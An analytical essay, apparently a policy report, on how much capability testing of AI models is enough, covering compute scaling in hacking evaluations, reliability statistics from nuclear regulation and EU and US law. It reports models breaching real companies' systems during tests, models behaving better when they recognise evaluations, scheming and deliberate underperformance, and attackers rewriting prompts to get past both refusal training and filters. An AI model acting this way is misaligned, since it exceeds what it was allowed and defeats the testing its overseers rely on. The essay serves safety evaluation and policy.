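The value of the test rises with the chance of an undiscovered capability until that chance reaches about 2.2 per cent, where the two kinds of safeguard have the same expected cost, and then falls. Beyond that point, the test can only save the developer the cost of strong safeguards. On this comparison, the first round is worth £8 million only if the chance is between about 1.5 and 3.2 per cent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

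A developer may not need a precise estimate to decide. If every credible estimate is above 6 per cent, it should install strong safeguards and need not run this round. If every credible estimate is below 0.1 per cent, even a factor of 10 would not require the round. When the estimates are spread between these figures, the calculation cannot show whether the round is required. Because section 40 puts the burden of proof on the accused, a developer that relied on an estimate of 0.1 per cent would need evidence for it, such as what similar models can do.

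The 60 per cent detection rate is also a guess, and a developer could exploit it. A round that found only 20 per cent of dangerous capabilities would be worth £1.76 million, too little to justify spending £8 million at a factor of 3. A developer with poor methods could therefore argue that its tests were not worth running. It should have to base its valuation on the best method reasonably available to it.

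Each later round may find more or less than the assumed half of what remains. A second round that repeats the same prompts might find almost nothing new, while one that uses a new technique could find more than the first round did.

### Results that other people can use

A test may be useful beyond the release for which the developer runs it, because the test tools and results can both make it easier to judge the next model. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on a new set of hacking problems, it also ran two older models on the same problems to compare the scores.

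A developer can share the cost of reusable testing tools between its models. If £5 million of the £8 million pays for tools that it will use on five models, each model's share is £1 million. Adding the remaining £3 million for running the tests brings the cost of the first round to £4 million per model, which is less than its value of £5.28 million. The developer would then have to run the round even at a disproportion factor of 1.

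Benefits to other companies' customers are harder to include. Suppose four competitors have models so similar to the developer's that either all five have the capability or none does, and every company would install strong safeguards if one of them found it. The first round would then be worth about £26 million to society. In health economics, YHEC's *Expected value of sample information (EVSI)* (2016) recommends using EVSI to design studies with their value to society in mind. But section 3 of the 1974 Act concerns risks from an employer's own undertaking, so it probably could not require a developer to pay for a test because of what its competitors would learn.

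This is a good reason for governments to pay for some testing, or for developers to share the cost. Otherwise each company may wait for another to test first, since one published result could make everyone else's test less valuable.

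## What does more elicitation find, and what does it cost?

More elicitation often finds more capability, and the computation can be cheap. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave ten recent models up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for each hacking task, all ten were still improving at the limit. An attempt of that size cost about $10 on average. Expert time, delay and the danger of the tests are harder to price. In 2026, for example, models under evaluation broke into real companies' systems. Performance curves can help a developer predict what more spending on the same method would find, but they are a poor guide to the results of a different method.

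### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, published on the same day. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

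The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. Within the Standard harness, a run at medium reasoning effort cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6 per cent. High spending therefore does not show that a developer elicited a model well.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an even larger gap. OpenAI already used both settings in its products. A developer that left such settings out of a safety test could hardly claim not to have known about them, though an outside tester might not know about them unless the developer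 disclosed them.

### Five solutions for $220,000

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of AI models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. The model Astra settled two, for $218 and $247, and four other models settled none.

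Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra settled five of the 68. The computation cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so the three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each.

The comparison is rough, partly because of an accounting error. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software calculated Astra's spending at another model's prices, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost about $550. Astra settled one of the three extra conjectures during the benchmark run, for $405, but Epoch AI left that result out of the score because it had cost too much.

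The 14 successful attempts, including repeat solutions of the same conjectures, cost about $4,600 in total. The other 98 per cent or so of the money went on attempts that settled nothing, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempts those would be.

Astra settled two of the five conjectures in only one of three attempts each. If its chance of success on each attempt was one in three, all three attempts would fail about 30 per cent of the time. Epoch AI tried most of the others between two and five times, so Astra may have been able to settle some of those too.

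The puzzle games and the conjectures test capability, not hazard. Disproving a conjecture about sets of numbers harms nobody, so these results can't be used to estimate the value of harm averted, which a disproportion argument needs. They show only how much results can change with money and method. A hazard test would also need a different measure of success. An average of 3 per cent looks poor on a mathematics benchmark, but a model that could carry out 3 per cent of a set of serious attacks might be very dangerous.

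### Hacking tasks and the computation budget

AISI's work is closer to a hazard test because it measures skills that criminals could use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of AISI's results. The first came from 71 separate hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. The second came from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. Models had five attempts at each task and learned whether they had succeeded.

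The researchers counted a curve as flat if, at its final rate of growth, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. On the separate tasks, none of the ten models' curves were flat. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving, while the curves for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had flattened. Sonnet 4.5, the older model, seems to have been stuck. Mythos Preview's curve probably flattened because the model had already completed most of the steps.

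AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have missed those abilities.

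The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this by the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because, as AISI explains elsewhere, recent models succeed so often without the 2.5-million-token limit that its tasks are too short to measure them properly.

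McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on other subjects, where extra tokens made much less consistent a difference:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
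| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software are small partly because testers already use large budgets there.

On HealthBench, scores stayed flat when a single long attempt was given more tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided 10 million tokens between ten attempts, instead of using them all on one, and counted the best, the share of answers above their pass mark rose from 50 to 78 per cent. A user would still need some way to recognise the best of the ten answers.

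AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. This makes hacking results a poor guide to biology and chemistry, where a model cannot easily test whether its advice works.

The curves also leave out two important kinds of elicitation: fine-tuning the models and having experts design tools for each test. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound. Nobody appears to have published a similar curve for fine-tuning or expert help in the most hazardous parts of biology and chemistry. The fine-tuning papers cited in *Confirmation bias* and OpenAI's expert tests of ChatGPT agent don't show how much another month of the same work would find.

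### What the testing costs

Most of the published figures are for computation:

| Test | Published cost |
|---|---|
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, best run with each harness | $26,098 and $18,817 |
| Astra on 68 Erdős conjectures, benchmark run | roughly $20,000 |
| Astra on the same conjectures, all attempts | over $220,000 |
| AISI's separate hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens | about $10 an attempt on average, always under $60 |
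| The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | about $85 an attempt with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |

At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. A large developer could not plausibly call that grossly disproportionate to the risk of releasing a model that can break into computer systems. If a round of testing cost £8 million, as in the earlier invented example, nearly all of that would have to be spent on something other than running the attempts.

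Computation can still become expensive, because each equal gain requires doubling the budget. If the average cost rose in proportion to the budget, the same set of attempts would cost about $3.6 million after ten more doublings. The argument from cost therefore becomes stronger as the budget grows.

Falling prices further weaken the cost argument for omitting a test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model anyone can download, compared with about $85 for the two Anthropic models. DeepSeek's model did not get as far through The Last Ones. But low prices also help attackers, and a developer would struggle to justify omitting a test that a criminal could afford to run.

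Specialists must write the tasks and often mark the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another mathematics project, First Proof, in which 30 expert referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. Epoch AI avoided this work by requiring proofs that a computer could check. Experts have no such shortcut for most questions about dangerous biology or chemistry, and finding out whether a model helps a novice may take a laboratory trial with human participants.

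ARC Prize's human tests give some idea of what participants cost. ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About 500 people took part, so one session each would have cost about $57,500 before the $5 payments. A laboratory trial would also need supervisors, equipment and safety measures, and would take much longer than 90 minutes.

Delay may be the largest cost, but it is also the easiest to exaggerate. For a model that earns £100 million a month, a one-month delay would cost about £420,000 in interest (at 5 per cent a year) if customers waited, but could cost almost £100 million if they went to a competitor. The computation need not take long, because a developer can run many attempts at once. Astra's slowest successful attempt at an Erdős conjecture took 84 hours.

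### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*, OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorized access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic did not name the organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident was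 in April, but that Anthropic had identified all three only by 24 July.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a third party's test environment was wrongly configured and that the models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards. AISI separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had intentionally given it internet access. Thorough elicitation normally involves removing safeguards and providing tools, so a better test of a model's abilities can also be more dangerous.

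Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) says the company halted external tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed after "several weeks", although Gizmodo found no end date for the pause in Anthropic's post. If Reuters is right, the halt lasted less than six weeks. Anthropic missed whatever the external tests would have found in that time.

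Counting the danger of a test as part of the developer's sacrifice can give an absurd answer. Suppose a test would avert £1 million of expected harm, cost the developer £2 million and expose outsiders to £3 million of expected harm. The total sacrifice would be £5 million. At a disproportion factor of 10, the limit on sacrifice would be £10 million, so the developer would have to run the test even though it would make the public less safe.

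The harm a test averts and the harm it causes both fall on the public, so the developer should subtract the harm caused from the harm averted before applying the disproportion factor. It is a mistake to multiply only the harm averted. In this case the test causes £2 million more harm than it averts, so no disproportion factor could make it necessary.

The answer will usually be to make the test safer. If the developer spent another £500,000 on isolating the model and cut the danger to £100,000, the test would avert £900,000 of harm overall at a cost of £2.5 million, since the extra spending counts as part of the sacrifice. The test would then be required even at a factor of 3.

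A developer should be cautious about estimating this danger from past incidents. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, but a faulty setup caused them. The risk will be lower in a well-isolated test and could be much higher if somebody repeats the mistake with a more capable model.

### Can a developer predict what the next round would find?

AISI's results suggest that if a model's success rate has risen by 3 percentage points with each of the last few doublings, another doubling will probably add about 3 more, provided the tasks and method stay the same. AISI has also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take, although individual tasks vary a lot. It is still developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

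Predictions of this kind concern average scores, so they do not identify the next task a model will solve, which may be the one that matters most for safety. They also do not carry over easily to new models, which AISI found gain more from extra computation than older ones. Over the past year, the best models' time horizons on hacking tasks rose about 60 per cent faster when AISI measured them with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

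The effect of changing the method is even harder to predict. Astra's scores with the Standard harness gave no indication that it would reach 99.9 per cent with the other one. A developer with a good curve could therefore argue that another doubling of the same test is not worth its cost, but could not use the curve to justify skipping a different kind of test.

Failed searches can also be a poor forecast of how soon AI will solve a problem. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the Erdős conjectures without settling any of them. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved, 12 more than Astra had solved in Epoch AI's attempts. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. OpenAI may have used a better model, so the later solutions do not prove that Epoch AI tested Astra badly.

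Anthropic acknowledges that its safety audits before release similarly gave no warning of the serious misbehaviour behind the July incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which should help it recognise a repeat but may not reveal a different problem.

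## What can be shown when testing cannot prove a hazard absent?

If tests resemble real use, a long run without a failure can show that software rarely fails, but in practice it cannot demonstrate a rate lower than about one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 uses. British nuclear regulators therefore also look at how carefully the developer built the software and what independent checks found. They limit the reliability an operator may claim and expect a backup system. AI developers could copy much of this approach, but the statistics apply badly to AI models, because people search for a model's weaknesses and some models can recognise a test.

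### How many clean tests support a claim?

A reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down when its sensors show something dangerous. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. If the system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of handling n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the operator wants to claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that p is below 1 in 1,000. It needs a test so long that a system which failed 1 in 1,000 times would pass it no more than 1 per cent of the time:

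(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 4.6 / p

| Failure probability to rule out | Demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |

Each tenfold improvement in the claim takes ten times as many tests, and a single failure ends the run.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real test of this kind. An electricity company offered to show its regulator that a reactor's software-based protection system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Both sides accepted that the company's simulator produced realistic demands, and the system had to handle 5,000 of them without a failure. Littlewood and Wright do not name the reactor, but it was probably Sizewell B. The target was modest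 because the reactor also had a simple backup that did not use software. The test was not part of the licensing process, which relied on qualitative arguments.

Littlewood and Wright were mainly interested in what should happen if the software fails partway through the test. The company would have to repair the fault, and might then expect to take the same test again. They object that any software will eventually pass if it can keep retaking the test. They also treat an early failure as evidence that the software may be poor. By their calculation, a failure on the 1,000th demand should lengthen the next test to 5,635 demands, and a failure on the first demand should lengthen it to 6,634.

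An AI developer that finds a way round its safeguards, blocks it and reruns the same test is in a similar position. A clean second run is weaker evidence than a clean first run would have been, especially if the developer needed only a few attempts to find the weakness. Even the longer tests rely on the assumption that the repair introduced no new fault.

Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a system that passes with 99 per cent confidence as if its failure probability were known to be 1 in 1,000. There is still a 1 per cent chance that the probability is higher, and the calculation does not show how much higher. This matters little if the worst case is 1 in 500, but a great deal if it is 1 in 2.

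### Why testing cannot support very strong claims

Some safety targets are far too strict for this method to demonstrate. Aviation authorities have asked for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer whose only evidence is that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. For that observer, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. Anyone who claims a million hours after testing for 1,000 must therefore have believed something close to that claim before the test began.

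Finding and repairing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In test data from a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose by a factor of about 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, but reaching the 130th took nearly 12 times as much total running time as reaching the 40th. Frequent faults tend to be found first, so removing each of the rarer ones that remain prevents fewer failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

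Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour missions. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. A test with acceptably small chances of approving a bad system or rejecting a good one would take 342 years.

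Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, three moderately reliable programs could make a highly reliable system. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence but can never confirm it for extremely reliable software, because the tests would take too long.

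A good track record does not supply the missing proof either. If a company's method has succeeded on all of its last ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next project will succeed. The formula assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Combining a good record with tests that found no failures strengthens the case, but not dramatically.

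These results do not show that software is unsafe. A program may be as reliable as its designers hope, but they will not know until it has been in use for a very long time.

### What nuclear regulators accept instead

One response is to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidance drafted in 1991 did not allow an operator to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, according to Littlewood and Strigini. HSE used the same figure in 1992. An operator that needs a lower probability of failure has to add another safeguard, such as the hardwired backup that HSE insisted on.

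Adding a backup can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If the software and the backup each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both will fail on one in a million. An operator could test each of them on 4,603 demands, whereas showing the same figure for a single system would take about 4.6 million. The weak point is the assumption of independence, which is easier to defend for a hardwired backup than for a second program. Even with a hardwired backup, both systems could be designed around the same mistake about which conditions are dangerous.

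ONR also expects an operator to justify the software itself in two ways (Parkes, 2022, *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*). The operator must demonstrate "production excellence", meaning high quality at every stage from the first specification to the finished system. It must also take "independent confidence building measures", in which people independent of the developers examine the software with methods different from those used to produce it.

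Careful development and independent checking each make up for a weakness in the other. A careful team can still misunderstand what the software has to do, and independent checkers may notice the mistake. But checkers see only a sample of what the software can do, so they have good reason to ask whether its developers worked carefully.

This approach still includes statistical testing, which a reactor safety report from EDF Energy (2012) covers in a section on production excellence and independent confidence-building. There is less agreement on how far such measures should affect the numbers in a risk assessment, and a research report for ONR recommends more guidance on using them to estimate software reliability. In its draft principles of July 2026, ONR changes the term "computer-based safety systems" to "programmable safety systems" so that it also covers programmable hardware.

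Civil aviation authorities made a bigger concession. Draft guidance from 1992 for certifying airliner software said that no available method could estimate the chance of software errors with enough confidence, so it set no numerical requirement and relied on good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini considered this far short of the assurance needed, which is fair if the target is one failure in a billion hours. But the authorities could not have enforced a numerical requirement when nobody knew how to show that software met it.

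### Deciding how much work is enough

Suppose a reactor protection system faces one demand a year and a failure would cause £1 billion of harm. If tests support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is £1 million a year. Ten times as many clean tests would support 1 in 10,000 and reduce the expected harm to £100,000 a year. That £900,000 reduction reflects stronger evidence about the same software. Extra tests can make the reactor safer only by finding a fault that somebody then repairs, or by leading the operator to add protection. If the regulator does not accept claims below 1 in 10,000, further clean tests would not lower the official figure either.

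Regulators therefore judge how much effort is enough mainly by what depends on the software. Many industries use "safety integrity levels", which are set by how much a system has to reduce the risk. Standards recommend more demanding methods at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the highest level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) likewise expects the depth of a safety demonstration to increase with the risk and the hazard.

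This works as a form of good practice, but nobody can easily show that the extra work makes the software safer.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should measure reliability wherever they can, because it helps to show that the risk of the whole system is ALARP. Ashmore worked at the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, but the argument is his own and not ministry policy. He accepts that measurement will not always be practical, so standards are unlikely to require it explicitly. A team that only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce the risk.

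His argument fits HSE's view that following good practice is not always enough.

The 2007 edition of the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56 requires a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a particular use and setting. Such a case can include non-numerical evidence, but it can also become a formality. Safety cases that merely confirm what a company had already decided are called "paper safety", a term associated with the official review that followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

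### Which assumptions hold for an AI model?

AI developers can afford long tests more easily than nuclear operators can. AISI paid $10 an attempt for its separate hacking tasks. At that price, 4,603 attempts would cost about $46,000 and 46,050 about $460,000. But a clean result would be hard to interpret, because each assumption behind the formula is doubtful for an AI model.

The reactor test used demands that resembled those the system would meet in service. Nobody has a comparable simulator for what millions of people will ask a new model to do. A developer could draw test questions from conversations with its previous model to get useful evidence about ordinary requests. But those conversations would contain few attempts by skilled attackers, and people will try new things with a more capable model. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that conventional software's reliability in one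 setting does not predict its reliability in another.

The formula also assumes that dangerous inputs arrive by chance, as they do at a reactor. Suppose 1 in 10,000 prompts gets past a model's safeguards. A test with 4,603 random prompts would include none of these about 63 per cent of the time. Missing them might be tolerable if users also chose their prompts at random. But an attacker keeps trying until a prompt works, then reuses it and may publish it. The safeguards then fail close to 100 per cent of the time for anyone who copies it, even though the model has not changed.

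Attackers also weaken the argument for a backup. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a separate filter to catch what gets through. If each independently missed 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, only 1 in a million would pass both. But an attacker can rewrite a request until it passes both, so the failures are not independent. Limits on who can use the model are a better backup in this respect, because rewriting a request does not get around them.

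A reactor's software changes only through controlled modification, whereas a released model may gain tools, a memory or a new interface, and anyone who downloads it can train it further. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm to reliability, so evidence from before a change does not automatically apply afterwards. The developer would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each substantial change.

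In capability tests, better elicitation also changes the success rate itself, as Astra's two scores on the same puzzle games showed. If a model fails 4,603 random hacking tasks, the developer can say that it seldom succeeds at such tasks with those prompts and tools. More attempts with the same method reduce uncertainty only about that method, and the developer cannot randomly sample methods that nobody has invented.

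### Models that recognise a test

A protection system cannot distinguish a simulated emergency from a real one, but some recent AI models can apparently distinguish a test from real use, at least some of the time. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Developers and outside evaluators have reported models writing in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and in some experiments models behaved better when they identified a task as a possible test. Evaluation awareness is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

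Test results can be misleading even if a model recognises only some of its tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous on 1 in 100 real tasks, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves safely in those. It will then misbehave in only 1 in 2,000 tests, so it has about a 10 per cent chance of passing 4,603 in a row. If it misbehaved as often in tests as in real use, it would almost never pass them all. If it recognised every test, the developer would learn nothing about how it behaves in use, however many tests it ran.

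OpenAI and Apollo Research have reported a training method that reduced a model's scheming, meaning covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats this as an implicit argument about risk reduction and suggests that a developer might accept what remains as residual risk. The fall is encouraging, but part of it could come from models becoming better at noticing when they are being tested. A developer would need to rule this out before using the lower figure in an ALARP argument.

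For a capability test, the corresponding worry is that a model might deliberately do badly. *The Elicitation Game* showed that researchers can train models to hide an ability, but not that models commonly do so without such training. A developer can make its tests more realistic, fine-tune the model to draw out hidden abilities, or look inside the model for signs that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. These precautions should make a clean result more convincing, but none gives the developer a known detection rate to put into a formula.

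High scores are much less affected. A model that completes a simulated attack on a company network is able to do so whether or not it knew the network was simulated.

### Safety cases for AI models

Since 2024, several AI developers and AISI have taken up safety cases, the structured arguments used in the nuclear and offshore industries. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method.

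Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on release. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to deploy. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they took throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues therefore want AI safety cases to begin before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model. They also want developers to log hazards, record what they did about each one, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk.

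They illustrate this with two hazards: a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For the weapons hazard, a developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse requests, and then add further safeguards because neither step is perfect.

This resembles ONR's two-part approach and would make a developer less dependent on tests of the finished model. But programmers write nuclear software to a specification, so reviewers can check whether each part does what it should, whereas nobody specifies most of what an AI model learns from its training data. Careful records can show what a developer did to prevent a dangerous ability, but they are weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The argument that a model is safe would have to rely more on independent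 checks than the argument for a reactor does. Similar questions remain open in the nuclear industry, where a route map for regulating AI that the consultancy Adelard prepared for ONR still includes priority areas for research.

Feakins and colleagues discuss ALARP only briefly. They note that even a tiny chance of a catastrophe that ends human control would make the severity appear infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this problem. They do not explain how to compare a cost with an infinite harm, how to calculate the benefit of more testing, or when to stop. Their worked example shows how a developer could organise its evidence, but it does not show that the evidence would be sufficient for any actual model.

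The Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue for as long as a system is in service. Feakins and colleagues therefore call it questionable to interpret British defence standards as allowing testing to stop once a company has a single compelling safety case, as another group of AI researchers had done.

Di Francesco and colleagues offer a stopping rule based on comparing the cost of further testing with its value. They also want independent auditors to check which decisions depend on a model, how it might fail, and whether the company monitors it as conditions change. This advice is also sensible for language models.

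They think the framework applies broadly to models that inform important decisions, but their weld example had several advantages that a general-purpose AI model lacks. The list of defects was short, each image had a known right answer, and nothing was trying to deceive the software. Even so, the evidence was thin, because by the formula for clean tests, the 60 correctly recognised images of lack of penetration rule out only an error rate above about 7 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The calculation also depends on the 60 images being typical of the welds the company will inspect.

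A company could improve that figure by collecting more X-rays. For an AI model facing inventive users, more results from the same test would not give the developer a defensible probability for the calculation. The developer would have to justify the release with other evidence, such as independent tests that use different methods and safeguards that do not depend on the test results.

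## Do present AI laws set a limit on elicitation?

None of the AI laws discussed here lets a developer stop eliciting because the cost has become grossly disproportionate to the risk. The European Union comes closest to specifying how much elicitation is required. Developers that sign its code of practice must use state-of-the-art elicitation, with no express exception for cost. The laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to disclose their methods. Britain's 1974 Act contains the SFAIRP test, but no court appears to have decided whether the Act covers the release of an AI model.

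| Law or code | What it requires of testing | Adequacy or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least state-of-the-art elicitation | Both |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Tests suited to the system's intended purpose | Adequacy |
| California, SB 53 | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | Disclosure, and keeping the promise |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Assessment of risks | Mainly disclosure |
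| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California, with outside audits from 2028 | Disclosure, and independent checks of compliance |
| Britain, section 3 of the 1974 Act | Tests that are reasonably practicable | Adequacy, if the Act applies |

### How much elicitation the European code requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that gives the details. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so it has to show compliance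 another way.

The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model systematically so that testers can measure the full range of its likely capabilities. Signatories must use methods that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk of a model deliberately underperforming. The chapter's examples of such methods include more computation, better tools and fine-tuning.

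"State of the art" here means the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A signatory might therefore have to use a method that only two or three leading developers use, although HSE's policy would not normally require it.

The code also sets two minimums. A signatory must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and must test with tools equivalent to those it expects users to have. If criminals could fine-tune the model, a test that used only prompts would not be enough.

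There is no figure for how much those criminals might spend. Samwald and colleagues, writing about protecting models from theft rather than misuse, describe attackers equivalent to about ten cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a developer assumed that the same group would misuse its model, it would have to match the group's skill and patience as well as its computing budget. At the $10 or so that AISI paid for each hacking attempt, €1 million would buy roughly 100,000 attempts.

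Evaluators must also have enough time, staff and computation, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days for designing, running and analysing the tests is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because this figure is an example of adequate time, a developer could not cite it as a reason to stop testing after 20 business days.

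### What excuses a signatory from doing more

The code's proportionality principle ties the amount of scrutiny to the risk, not to its cost. Under it, a developer may do less when the risk is small, but not merely because the next test is expensive. The Commission might still take cost into account when it judges what is "adequate" or "appropriate".

A signatory can use methods below the state of the art if these "conclusively" rule out the risk. That standard is demanding, but a small model might meet it if it failed at the simplest steps of an attack even with generous help. Signatories also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and the code recognises more efficient methods if a developer can demonstrate equal or better safety.

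A further concession applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. The main benefit is that the developer does not need outside evaluators. A developer that looks for qualified outside evaluators but cannot find any may also proceed without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

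A developer that has tested very little would find it hard to use proportionality as an excuse. Signatories must also gather information that does not depend on tests of the new model, such as what other models can do and how fast capabilities are improving. They must then add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. Samwald and colleagues do not say how large the margin should be, so two developers with the same test results could reach different decisions.

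A signatory that has finished its tests before release must still update its report to the Commission's AI Office if testing methods improve materially, or if users get new tools that change what the model can do. This is stricter than a duty to consider retesting, because the update must be based on a full new assessment, though the developer can reuse the parts of the earlier one that still hold.

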